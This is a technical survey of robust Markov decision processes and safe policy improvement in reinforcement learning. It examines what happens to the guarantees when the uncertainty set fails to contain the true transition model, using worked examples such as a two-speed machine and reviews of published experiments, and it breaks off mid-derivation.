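# Robust MDPs and Safe Policy Improvement When the Uncertainty Set Misses the True MDP

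## Robust planning, safe policy improvement and the condition both depend on

Robust planning is a way to make a series of decisions without knowing the exact probabilities of their outcomes. The planner considers a set of possible probability models and looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose worst result over that set is best. Safe policy improvement starts from a policy already in use and some recorded data, and seeks a new policy that will do no worse. Both subjects lie between operations research and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards how to act), and matter most where trial and error is expensive. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, mention medical care, agriculture and robotics.

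These methods are attractive because the rule they compute comes with a guarantee that, with probability 95 percent, for example, it will earn at least a stated amount or at least as much as the old rule did. The guarantee depends on the true environment being one of the models in the set or, for methods that don't use a set, on the true return lying within bounds computed from the data.

### Markov decision processes

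A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition model $P$, which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The "Markov" assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), gives a three-state example that shows most of what follows. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state with probability $1-p$. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, and the other states give 0. The process returns to the start from both the good and the bad state.

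The usual yardstick for a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function $v(s)$ is the same quantity for a process that begins in state $s$. In the example, if a policy reaches the good state from the start with probability $q$, a few lines of algebra give $v(\text{start})=\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.7$. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 3.32, and always choosing action 2 is worth 1.42.

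When the planner knows $P$, the best achievable value function solves the Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the solution, and choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

In practice, $P$ has to be estimated, usually from past data. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes the practice at the time as treating the estimate as the truth and solving the Bellman equation with it. But the solution can be very sensitive to small errors in the probabilities, and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) starts from this problem.

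A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy $\pi$. Researchers conventionally describe the minimisation as the move of an opponent called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the model that gives it the lowest value.

Suppose that in the three-state example the planner believes $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Always choosing action 1 is the best robust policy, and its robust value is 2.84, the value at $p=0.6$. If the true $p$ is 0.7, the policy earns 3.32, so the guarantee holds. If the true $p$ is 0.5, the policy earns 2.37, less than guaranteed. At $p=0.3$ it earns 1.42, half the guaranteed amount, and action 2 would have been the right choice. The planner's calculation doesn't distinguish these cases because it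 uses only values of $p$ inside the interval.

Solving the max-min problem directly is hard in general. Grand-Clément gives a proof that for a general convex uncertainty set it is NP-hard even to find the worst-case return of one fixed policy: a fast method for that would also decide whether a network has a round trip through every node, a classic intractable problem. So nearly everyone adds an assumption called rectangularity. The set must be a product of separate sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, one for each state and action, so that nature picks the worst next-state probabilities for each pair without regard to its choices elsewhere. Iyengar describes it as a form of independence, in which nature's choice at one state and action does not limit its later choices. The worst case then breaks up into small problems, and the robust value function satisfies the robust Bellman equation

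$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

Iyengar worked out this recursion in the early 2000s, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui independently in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Nilim and El Ghaoui also showed that, for suitable sets, it increases computation over ordinary planning by only a logarithmic factor. The method requires some form of rectangularity. Grand-Clément proves that the max-min form of the recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the convex hull of the set is a product over states. This is a weaker form of rectangularity, since nature may still link the actions within one state.

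Full rectangularity makes robust planning more pessimistic. Let $p$ in the example range from 0.4 to 0.8. A planner who accounts for both actions sharing the same $p$ can choose between them with equal probability and reach the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, for a value of 2.37. Under full rectangularity, the worst case can combine $p=0.4$ for action 1 with $p=0.8$ for action 2, which cannot actually occur, and the best robust value drops to 1.89. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, argue that this is a serious drawback when a few common factors drive many transitions, as they do in many applications.

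This pessimism does not undermine the safety guarantee, though. Making a set rectangular by enlarging it adds impossible models but removes none, so the true model stays in the set if it was there before. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) relies on the same fact to replace an awkward set with a larger and simpler one. The computed value can only go down, so it remains a lower bound.

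### From data to an uncertainty set

Containment is the condition that the true transition model $P^{\star}$ belongs to the uncertainty set. A planner with data can build a set that satisfies it with high probability. For each state and action, the planner counts how often each next state followed and divides by the number of visits $n$ to get the frequencies $\hat{p}$. The set for that pair contains every distribution within some radius of $\hat{p}$ in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences, which is never more than 2).

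Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, derive the radius from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. With $S$ states and $n$ independent samples, the probability that the observed frequencies lie at L1 distance $\epsilon$ or more from the true probabilities is at most $(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. The factor $2^S$ comes from the number of subsets of next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any such subset, so the inequality has to cover them all. There are $SA$ pairs of state and action, where $A$ is the number of actions, and the user allows a total failure probability $\delta$. Giving each pair an equal share $\delta/(SA)$ and solving for the distance yields

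$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

Adding up the shares shows that all the pairs are inside their balls at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For 25 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 25.2. The radius is about 0.71 after 100 visits to a state-action pair and 0.07 after 10,000. Moving probability $m$ from one state to another changes the L1 distance by $2m$, so a radius of 0.71 allows about 0.35 of the probability to move from the best next state to the worst one. With 12 visits or fewer, the radius exceeds 2 and the set includes every distribution over next states. Visiting every pair 100 times requires 12,500 recorded transitions, and visiting every pair 10,000 times requires 1.25 million.

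Most of that logarithm, 17.3 of the 25.2, comes from the term $2^S$. Tightening $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 has little effect by comparison, raising the radius after 100 visits only from 0.71 to 0.73. Adding states has a much larger effect. The visits needed for each pair grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the number of pairs grows too, so the dataset has to grow about quadratically with the number of states, as Petrik and Russell note. This is why so much of the literature looks for smaller sets, although a smaller set can more easily miss the true MDP.

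Petrik and Russell use a Bayesian method to shrink the set. They start from a prior over transition models, update it on the data, and take the smallest ball that leaves at most $\delta/(SA)$ of the posterior probability outside. This changes what the guarantee means. With Weissman's inequality, $P^{\star}$ is fixed and the probability is over the datasets one might have collected. The Bayesian probability is over models given the dataset actually collected, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the prior.

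### Why containment is enough

A three-line argument shows that the guarantee is valid if the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true MDP. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy the planner computes, and let $L=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\hat\pi,P)$ be its robust value.

1. If $P^{\star}\in\mathcal{P}$, then $L\le R(\hat\pi,P^{\star})$, because a minimum over a set is no larger than the value at any one member.
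2. So the event "$L\le R(\hat\pi,P^{\star})$" happens whenever the event "$P^{\star}\in\mathcal{P}$" happens.
3. The second of these events has probability at least $1-\delta$, and therefore so has "$L\le R(\hat\pi,P^{\star})$".

That makes $L$ a certified lower bound. Grand-Clément leaves the short proof to the reader as an exercise. The bound holds even though the planner chooses $\hat\pi$ using the same data that produced the set. Such reuse normally invalidates a statistical guarantee, but line 1 holds for every policy at once, including the one chosen from the data. Petrik and Russell state the result for all policies simultaneously. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem take the same approach in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They first construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then find the policy with the best worst case over it.

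The implication runs one way only. Containment suffices for a valid bound, but some smaller sets give valid bounds without it.

When the true MDP lies outside the uncertainty set but close to it, a lemma of Petrik and colleagues limits how far the true return can fall below the robust value. If two transition models differ by at most $\epsilon$ in L1 distance at every state and action, and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the values of any one policy under the two models differ by at most $\gamma R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The shortfall is therefore at most this amount if some model in the set is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. This bound is rarely small enough to be reassuring. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$ it equals $90\epsilon$, so guaranteeing a shortfall under 0.1 requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.001 or less. In the three-state example with an interval from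 0.6 to 0.8 and a true $p$ of 0.5, $\epsilon=0.2$. The bound is then 18, which exceeds the largest total return possible in the example, while the actual shortfall is 0.47. The actual shortfall depends on where the model error occurs, which the general bound does not take into account.

### Safe policy improvement

It is often useful to compare a new policy $\pi$ with the one an organisation already uses, called the baseline policy $\pi_B$. Petrik and colleagues define $\pi$ as safe if $R(\pi,P^{\star})\ge R(\pi_B,P^{\star})$. Safe policy improvement means using logged data to compute a policy that meets this requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$, or that falls short by no more than a stated margin.

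One way to use an uncertainty set for safe policy improvement is to accept a new policy only if its worst-case return over the set is at least the baseline's best-case return. This is safe if the set contains the true MDP, but it compares the two policies under different models. Petrik and colleagues construct a case with two models. The new policy earns 11 and the baseline 10 under one model, and they earn −9 and −10 under the other. The new policy is better by 1 under either model, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

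Their alternative is to choose the policy that maximises the worst-case difference,

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\big[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\big],$$

which evaluates both policies under the same model. The baseline itself scores zero here, so the best score is never negative, and under containment the solution is safe by the same three lines as before. Unfortunately the problem is NP-hard. The approximation that Petrik and colleagues propose sets the error to zero for every action the baseline takes, as if the data had pinned down those transitions exactly.

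That approximation gives up containment by design. Estimated frequencies almost never equal the true probabilities, so the reduced set will usually exclude $P^{\star}$, and the proof no longer applies. Petrik and colleagues argue that it should work anyway because the baseline generated most of the data in typical applications, so its transitions are well estimated, and because errors in those transitions tend to affect both policies alike. In their grid-world experiment, the method reliably improved on the baseline, even with few samples. But a policy that acted uniformly at random generated the data there, so the first reason hardly applies. The published curve is also a mean over 40 runs, which can be above the baseline even when some runs fall below it. The violation rate, the share of repeated trials in which the true return is lower than promised, would settle the matter.

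Two other routes to safe improvement avoid worst-case planning. One is to test a candidate policy's return. An algorithm proposes a new policy and estimates its return from data recorded under the baseline policy, typically by importance sampling, which reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely its actions are under the new policy. From the reweighted returns it computes a lower bound that should hold with probability $1-\delta$, and the new policy replaces the baseline only if this bound exceeds the baseline's performance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed this approach in two 2015 papers. It uses no set of transition models, so it does not depend on whether such a set contains $P^{\star}$. The corresponding error is a computed bound that exceeds the candidate's true return.

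The other route is to copy the baseline where data are scarce. Laroche and Trichelair introduced this approach in 2018 as safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. The algorithm counts the visits to each state-action pair. Where the count reaches a threshold, it optimises freely using the estimated model; elsewhere, the new policy must give each action the same probability as the baseline does. This requires the baseline's probabilities to be known. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where they must also be estimated from the data. Uncertainty about rarely tried actions then matters much less, since the new policy chooses them with the same probability as the baseline. Here, missing the true MDP means that, for some pair whose count reaches the threshold, the true transition probabilities are further from the estimate than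 the threshold is supposed to guarantee.

### Ways the condition can fail

The guarantee explicitly allows for some failures due to bad luck. With $\delta=0.05$, up to one dataset in twenty may be so unrepresentative that the true model falls outside the set. Petrik and Russell say that sets built from such inequalities are too conservative to be practical, so the violation rate in a well-behaved problem is likely to be far below $\delta$. Other kinds of failure can push the rate above $\delta$, and the computed bound looks the same when this happens.

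Some of the reasons an uncertainty set can miss the true MDP are statistical or mathematical. A planner who finds the guaranteed radius too large may apply a large-sample approximation to a small sample. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood-based sets are an early example. They suggest setting the size by resampling the data or by a large-sample Gaussian approximation, and Petrik and Russell object that such sets lack finite-sample guarantees. A proof can also be wrong. If the resulting formula is missing a term, software that implements it correctly will still produce sets at the wrong confidence level, and every later paper that borrows the formula will repeat the error.

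A wrong model class causes a different problem, because it can centre the uncertainty set on the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. The L1 ball is centred on the raw frequencies, which approach the true probabilities as the data grows. If a planner instead fits a simpler model, for instance by merging states or assuming a linear form, the fit may converge to something else. If it does, and the radius still shrinks with the number of samples, the set eventually excludes the truth, and more data only makes the exclusion more certain.

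The environment may also change after the data are collected. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for discounted problems without a time limit, the worst case is the same whether the transition probabilities stay fixed or vary at every step, so a robust policy already tolerates any change within the set. But they also say it is difficult to estimate a meaningful set for probabilities that vary, and they build theirs as though the probabilities were constant. Nothing ensures that a set built this way will include the changed environment.

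Finally, the records may omit a variable that matters, which can undermine the only assumption Petrik and Russell make about the dataset, that each recorded next state is a draw from $P^{\star}(s,a,\cdot)$. They require nothing of the policy that collected the data. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients and the records leave out how sick each patient was. The observed death rate after treatment then reflects the doctors' choices as well as the drug, and a new policy that gives the drug to different patients will meet different probabilities, no matter how many records the estimate uses.

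## When leaving out the true model breaks the guarantee and when it does not

When the true model lies outside the uncertainty set, the robust value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true return, but it may still be one. Whether it is depends first on which side of the set the true model lies. A machine with two speeds illustrates both outcomes.

### A machine with two speeds

At full speed (action A) the machine earns 1 per step, but at every step it breaks down for good with probability $p$, and a broken machine earns nothing. At reduced speed, which is the baseline policy, it earns 0.6 per step and never breaks. Let the discount factor be $\gamma=0.95$. The value of always running at full speed satisfies $v=1+0.95(1-p)v$, so

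$$v=\frac{1}{0.05+0.95\,p},$$

and the baseline is worth $0.6/0.05=12$. The two speeds are equally good at $p\approx 0.035$.

Suppose the planner's set holds every $p$ up to 0.02. The worst of these is 0.02 itself, where full speed is worth 14.49. That beats 12, so the planner switches to full speed and certifies 14.49. What the owner then gets depends on the true $p$:

| True $p$ | Return at full speed | At least the certified 14.49? | At least the baseline's 12? |
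|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.81 | yes | yes |
| 0.02 | 14.49 | yes | yes |
| 0.03 | 12.74 | no | yes |
| 0.05 | 10.26 | no | no |

Containment fails in the last two rows, but the owner ends up worse off than before only in the last one. The certified value was 2.49 above the baseline, so the new policy does harm only if the error exceeds 2.49. At $p=0.03$ the certified value is wrong, but the error is smaller than that and switching was still a good idea. At $p=0.05$ the error is 4.24, and the owner loses 1.74 compared with leaving the machine alone.

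Now let the set run from 0.02 to 0.05 and let the true $p$ be 0.01, so containment fails again. The planner gives full speed a robust value of 10.26, which is a valid lower bound on the true 16.81, and keeps the baseline because 12 is more than 10.26. The only harm is a missed improvement of 4.81. Violation rates don't count missed improvements, and probably nobody will discover this one because nobody runs the machine at full speed.

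### How large the shortfall can be

Let $\pi$ be the computed policy and $P'$ any model in the set, and write $R(\pi,P)$ for the return of $\pi$ under model $P$. Suppose the true model $P^\star$ is within L1 distance $\eta$ of $P'$ at every state and action that $\pi$ uses. The robust value is the minimum return of $\pi$ over the set, so it is at most $R(\pi,P')$. The true return therefore falls below the robust value by at most $R(\pi,P')-R(\pi,P^\star)$, the difference between the returns of the same policy under two models.

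Write $V'$ and $V^\star$ for the value functions of $\pi$ under the two models, and read $P'$ and $P^\star$ as the matrices of next-state probabilities when $\pi$ chooses the actions. The rewards are the same and cancel, which leaves

$$V'-V^\star=\gamma(P'V'-P^\star V^\star)=\gamma(P'-P^\star)V'+\gamma P^\star(V'-V^\star).$$

The last term contains the original difference again, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives

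$$V'-V^\star=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (P^\star)^t\;\gamma(P'-P^\star)V'.$$

The factor $\gamma(P'-P^\star)V'$ is the error made in a single step, that is, how much the model $P'$ overstates the value of what comes next. Each row of $P'-P^\star$ sums to zero, so the worst it can do is to place probability $\eta/2$ on the best state when it belongs on the worst. The overstatement is then $\gamma\eta/2$ times the span of $V'$, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and so

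$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,\operatorname{span}(V')}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

For the machine with $p=0.02$ in the set and 0.05 in reality, $\eta$ is 0.06 and the span is 14.49. The bound is 8.26, and the actual shortfall is 4.24. The difference follows from the sum. One step's error is $0.95\times 0.03\times 14.49=0.413$. The bound counts this error at every future step, with weights that total 20, but the real machine eventually breaks down, after which there is no more error. Its discounted running time is 10.26 steps, so the shortfall is $0.413\times 10.26=4.24$. A wrong probability therefore causes little shortfall if it is in a state the policy rarely visits, but can cause a shortfall close to the full bound if it is in a loop the policy never leaves.

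The bound grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows because more future steps count, and the span can grow at the same rate because each state's value adds up rewards over a longer future. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the span is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and substituting this gives the lemma of Petrik and colleagues with its $(1-\gamma)^2$. For the same two values of $p$ at $\gamma=0.99$, the actual shortfall at full speed is 16.75 and the bound is 99.7. The owner can lose at most the robust value, 33.56, so the bound is about three times the largest possible loss.

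How much of this is slack in the mathematics? Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, answer this for bounds that use only the distance, the discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1. The standard result of that kind, known as the simulation lemma, gives 11.4 for the machine at $\gamma=0.95$. Its proof lets the two models drift apart by a fresh $\eta$ at each step, and over a long horizon this adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr track instead how much the two processes still have in common. If both start in the same state, their distributions after $t$ steps still share at least $(1-\eta/2)^t$ of their probability. With identical rewards, this leads to

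$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta/2)},$$

which is 7.26 for the machine.

No formula in the same quantities can give a tighter bound, because some pair of models attains this one. The pair that Lobel and Parr construct is essentially a two-speed machine. Under one model, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and under the other, it moves to a zero-value state with probability $\eta/2$ at each step. A planner who believes that the machine never breaks, when in fact $p=0.03$, expects 20 and gets 12.74, a difference of 7.26. The span version can still be lower where the states have similar values, since it uses information that Lobel and Parr's bound leaves out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from changing the objective by which a model learns, rather than from a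 sharper analysis of the gap.

These bounds all require the distance from the true model to the set, which a planner whose set misses the true model doesn't know. Work on the gap between robust and true values often assumes that the set contains the true model. *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (2023), for example, makes this assumption, so its bound covers the gap caused by caution but not the error caused by excluding the true model.

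### What safety actually requires

The harmless case above, with the truth at 0.01 and the set starting at 0.02, is an instance of a general condition. Petrik and Russell prove that the robust value function $\hat v$ of the computed policy $\hat\pi$ is a valid lower bound whenever

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} p^{\mathsf T}\hat v\;\le\;(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}\hat v\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and } a=\hat\pi(s),$$

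where $p^{\mathsf T}\hat v$ is the expected value of the next state if its distribution is $p$. The set's most pessimistic forecast of the next value must be no higher than the true expectation, and this has to hold only for the one value function that the planner computed.

If the inequality holds, using the true probabilities instead of the worst case for one step gives a value of at least $\hat v$. Each further step with the true probabilities raises the value or leaves it unchanged. As the number of steps grows, the value converges to the true value function, which is therefore at least $\hat v$.

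For the machine with the uncertainty set from 0.02 to 0.05, $\hat v$ at full speed is 10.26 while running and 0 when broken. The worst forecast of the next value is $0.95\times 10.26=9.74$, which is below the true expectation of 10.15 at $p=0.01$, so the condition holds. If the set instead extends only up to 0.02 and the true $p$ is 0.05, the condition fails because the forecast of 14.20 exceeds the true expectation of 13.77.

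Containment makes the inequality hold for all value functions and all policies, but most of these cases are unnecessary for the guarantee. In the earlier three-state example, action 1 reaches the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$. Suppose the set allows $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8, but the true $p$ is 0.9. The robust value of always choosing action 2 is then 0.95, while its true value is 0.47, so that bound is false. This does no harm because the planner chooses action 1, whose robust value of 2.84 is below its true value of 4.26. Including 0.9 in the set would correct the bound for action 2, but the planner doesn't use that policy.

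### Building sets that are not confidence regions

Petrik and Russell turn this observation into an algorithm called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), which starts from a posterior distribution over transition models. The Bayesian setting matters because once the data are fixed, the computed value function is also fixed, and only $P^\star$ remains uncertain.

For a fixed state-action pair and value function $v$, the true expected next value $(p^\star)^{\mathsf T}v$ is one uncertain number. Let $g$ be the level that this number reaches or exceeds with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. A set gives a safe forecast for $v$ with that probability exactly when it includes at least one distribution with $p^{\mathsf T}v\le g$. For a single value function, the uncertainty set can therefore shrink to a single model that is almost certainly wrong. For example, a planner who is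 95 percent sure that the machine's $p$ is at most 0.05 can discard every model except $p=0.05$. The resulting bound of 10.26 holds with probability 95 percent, as it would for the whole interval.

The catch is circularity, since the right set depends on $\hat v$ and $\hat v$ depends on the set. RSVF deals with it by guessing and repairing:

1. Start a list with one value function. In the earlier version of the method, Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, use the value function of the policy that is optimal for the average model under the posterior.
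2. For each state and action, draw models from the posterior and find the level $g$ for every value function on the list. Then find the smallest L1 ball that includes, for each of them, at least one distribution whose expected next value is no higher than its $g$. A linear program chooses the centre and the radius together.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. This gives a policy and a new value function $\hat v$.
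4. Check whether the balls also pass the test for $\hat v$. If they do, stop and report the policy with its bound. If not, add $\hat v$ to the list and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, the safety condition holds at each state-action pair with posterior probability at least $1-\delta/(SA)$, so the probability that it fails at any of the $SA$ pairs is at most $\delta$. The balls need not be centred on the average model and may be far too small to count as confidence regions. The loop is not guaranteed to stop, so Petrik and Russell suggest limiting the number of rounds and then, wherever the test still fails, using their simpler Bayesian balls, known as credible sets.

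### What happened in the experiments

The first experiment has a single transition, from one state to five others whose values are fixed at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from a uniform prior, simulated 200 datasets for each sample size and used each method to compute a bound with 95 percent confidence. Planning with the average model gave the highest estimates and no meaningful protection. The Hoeffding sets (the L1 balls from Weissman's inequality) and the credible sets produced violations in 0 percent of datasets. RSVF produced them in about 5 percent, the rate $\delta=0.05$ permits, and its bounds were the tightest of the three.

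So the two methods that aim at containment were more conservative than the user had asked for. With 200 datasets, an observed violation rate of 5 percent has a margin of about 3 points either way, and zero violations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, but the contrast is still clear. A second version, in which the five states are stock levels and demand follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean, gave almost the same violation rates.

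The 5 percent violation rate disappeared when Petrik and Russell tested two whole MDPs, where every robust method, including RSVF, had a rate of 0 percent. The first was RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer can drift towards a small reward or swim against the current towards a large one. They ran it 100 times with a uniform prior. The second was a 20-state model of a growing population, in which a manager decides at each step whether to pay for a treatment that slows the growth. RSVF again gave tighter bounds than the credible sets, by almost a factor of two in the 2018 version of the population test.

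Russel and Petrik attribute the remaining slack to the way RSVF adds up failure probabilities across states, to its approximate construction of the sets, and to rectangularity. Giving up containment therefore seems to have removed only part of the excess caution. The conditions were also favorable to all the methods, because each dataset had the same number of samples from every state. Logged data from a working policy would almost never have this property.

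The theorem assumes that the level $g$ is exact, but in the experiments it is estimated from 1,000 posterior draws per state and action, which is a larger concern than the results suggest. With 20 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.05$, each state-action pair's share of the failure probability is 0.00125, so about one of the 1,000 draws should lie below the level that RSVF needs to estimate. The estimate therefore depends on the lowest one or two draws, which is acceptable only because there is slack elsewhere.

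### If the prior is wrong

A Bayesian guarantee of 95 percent gives a violation rate of 5 percent when the true model is drawn from the planner's own prior. Petrik and Russell drew the true model this way in their single-transition tests, so the tests could not show the effect of a bad prior.

Suppose the planner has 50 independent records of running the machine for one step at full speed, and a Beta(1, 99) prior for $p$, which has a mean of 1 percent and weighs about as much as 100 earlier records. Under this prior, the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.05 is less than 1 percent. If the 50 records show no breakdown, the posterior puts 95 percent of its probability on $p$ below 0.02, and the planner arrives at the same set that did the damage at the beginning.

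If the true $p$ is 0.05, the 95 percent limit is below 0.05 whenever the 50 records show fewer than three breakdowns. This makes the bound on full speed false about 54 percent of the time, when the guarantee allows at most 5 percent. In 28 percent of datasets, those with no breakdown or just one, the limit is low enough for the planner to abandon the baseline for a worse policy. A uniform prior would have produced no violations here, because its limit is 0.057 even for 50 records with no breakdowns.

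More data would fix this, since a prior with the weight of 100 records hardly matters next to 5,000 real ones. But an informative prior is most attractive when records are few, so the tightest Bayesian bounds tend to depend most on the prior. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a misspecified prior can also harm a related type of planner, which updates a prior over models as it acts. The paper describes a 2019 method by Sharma and colleagues that hedges against errors in the prior, but that method still assumes that the uncertainty has a particular parametric form, which may itself be wrong.

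### Outcomes that never appeared in the data

Some uncertainty sets exclude, by construction, transitions that may be possible in the true MDP. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell modified the Hoeffding sets to treat any transition missing from the dataset as impossible, in order to make the sets less conservative in problems where each state leads to only a few others. More generally, a set may allow the probabilities of the outcomes in the nominal model (the planner's best estimate) to vary while giving every other outcome probability zero. Sets defined by a limit on the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ always do this, because the relative entropy is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under the estimate $\hat p$.

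For the machine, this is worse than a small radius. If none of the 50 records contains a breakdown, the only observed outcome is that the machine keeps running. The set then contains only the model $p=0$, whatever its radius, and the planner certifies 20, the highest possible value. This happens in 7.7 percent of datasets when the true $p$ is 0.05, and in 36 percent when it is 0.02. For the same records and $\delta=0.05$, the unmodified L1 ball has a radius of 0.48 and includes any $p$ up to 0.24. Full speed then has a very cautious but valid robust value of 3.6, and the planner keeps the baseline.

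An outcome with probability $q$ fails to appear in $n$ visits with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is 37 percent for a 1 percent outcome and 100 visits. If a problem has 1,000 state-action pairs, each with one such outcome and each visited 100 times, the outcome will be missing from the data at 366 pairs on average. The uncertainty set would then almost certainly not contain the true model, whatever the nominal $\delta$.

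Even so, the modified sets had no violations in the five-state test. Petrik and Russell's own condition suggests why. Leaving out an outcome matters only if its value is lower than the values of the outcomes the set retains. In the test, the worst state had a value of 1 and the next worst had a value of 2, so leaving out the worst state changes the forecast only a little, and a large radius probably makes up for it. No radius helps with a breakdown, which is both rare and far worse than anything in the records.

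### Experiments that put the truth inside the set

Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, also use sets that keep the nominal model's outcomes. At each step, their online planner simulates possible futures from the current state and picks an action. It can stop at any time and report lower and upper bounds on the robust value that hold with certainty. These bounds account for futures the search has not yet explored, but not for errors in the uncertainty set, because that set defines the robust value.

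The tests use Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without slipping into a hole. In the main comparison, the true probability of slipping is 0.05, and the planner's assumed probability varies from 0.01 to 0.6. When planning 11 steps ahead, the robust planner keeps a nearly maximal return up to an assumed probability of 0.5, while ordinary tree search deteriorates sharply. Massas and Indelman choose the radius so that the uncertainty set contains the true model. In a further test, with 500 random seeds per configuration, they use the smallest radius for which the set still contains it.

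This is a fair way to test whether the planner makes good use of a correct set. It can't show what happens with an incorrect one, because the condition behind the guarantee holds in every run. Nor can it show what an overlooked outcome would do, since the true and the assumed model spread their slips over the same cells. And the smallest sufficient radius is available only to someone who knows the truth. Anyone else will sometimes choose one that is too small, and otherwise pay for one that is larger than necessary, and the experiment includes neither cost. (In the main comparison most of the assumed models are also too gloomy about slipping, which is usually the harmless direction.)

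Shazman and colleagues run a harder version of the test. In their 8-by-8 Frozen Lake, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4. The planning model raises this probability to $0.4+\rho$ next to the holes, where overestimating it is dangerous. The robust planner's uncertainty set has radius $\rho$, so the true model lies exactly on its edge. Over 1,000 seeds, the robust planner's average return was 0.171 at $\rho=0.2$ and 0.118 at $\rho=0.6$, compared with 0.123 and 0.080 for the ordinary planner. The ordinary planner reached 0.249 when given the true model.

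At $\rho=0.6$ the planning model never slips near the holes, so a set that kept only that model's outcomes would exclude the true model at any radius. The sets of Shazman and colleagues still contain the true model because they let probability move to any state, including a worthless failure state. But the planner has considerable help, since it knows the size of the model's error and applies robust planning only where the error occurs. Shazman and colleagues list the assumption of a known $\rho$ as a limitation and say that estimating it is often hard in practice, especially when the environment changes over time. Neither paper tests a radius of, say, half the necessary size and counts how often the true value drops below the robust one. That experiment would take little compute on the same grids.

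### Guarantees that weaken with distance

If nobody can be sure of the radius, perhaps the guarantee shouldn't stop at the boundary of the uncertainty set. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed a general framework in which the user sets an acceptable target and the method looks for the decision that best attains it when the actual probabilities differ from the assumed ones. Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, apply this idea to sequential decisions. They object that in robust MDPs the set's constraints do not apply outside it, where the error is "unpredictable and ignored".

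Their formulation describes a policy by $u(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers have to balance: visits to a state cannot exceed the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Arrivals depend on the transition model, so numbers that balance under the nominal model $\hat P$ will usually be off under another model $P$. Ruan and colleagues allow the imbalance to grow with the distance $\ell(P,\hat P)$ between the models and minimise the rate of growth:

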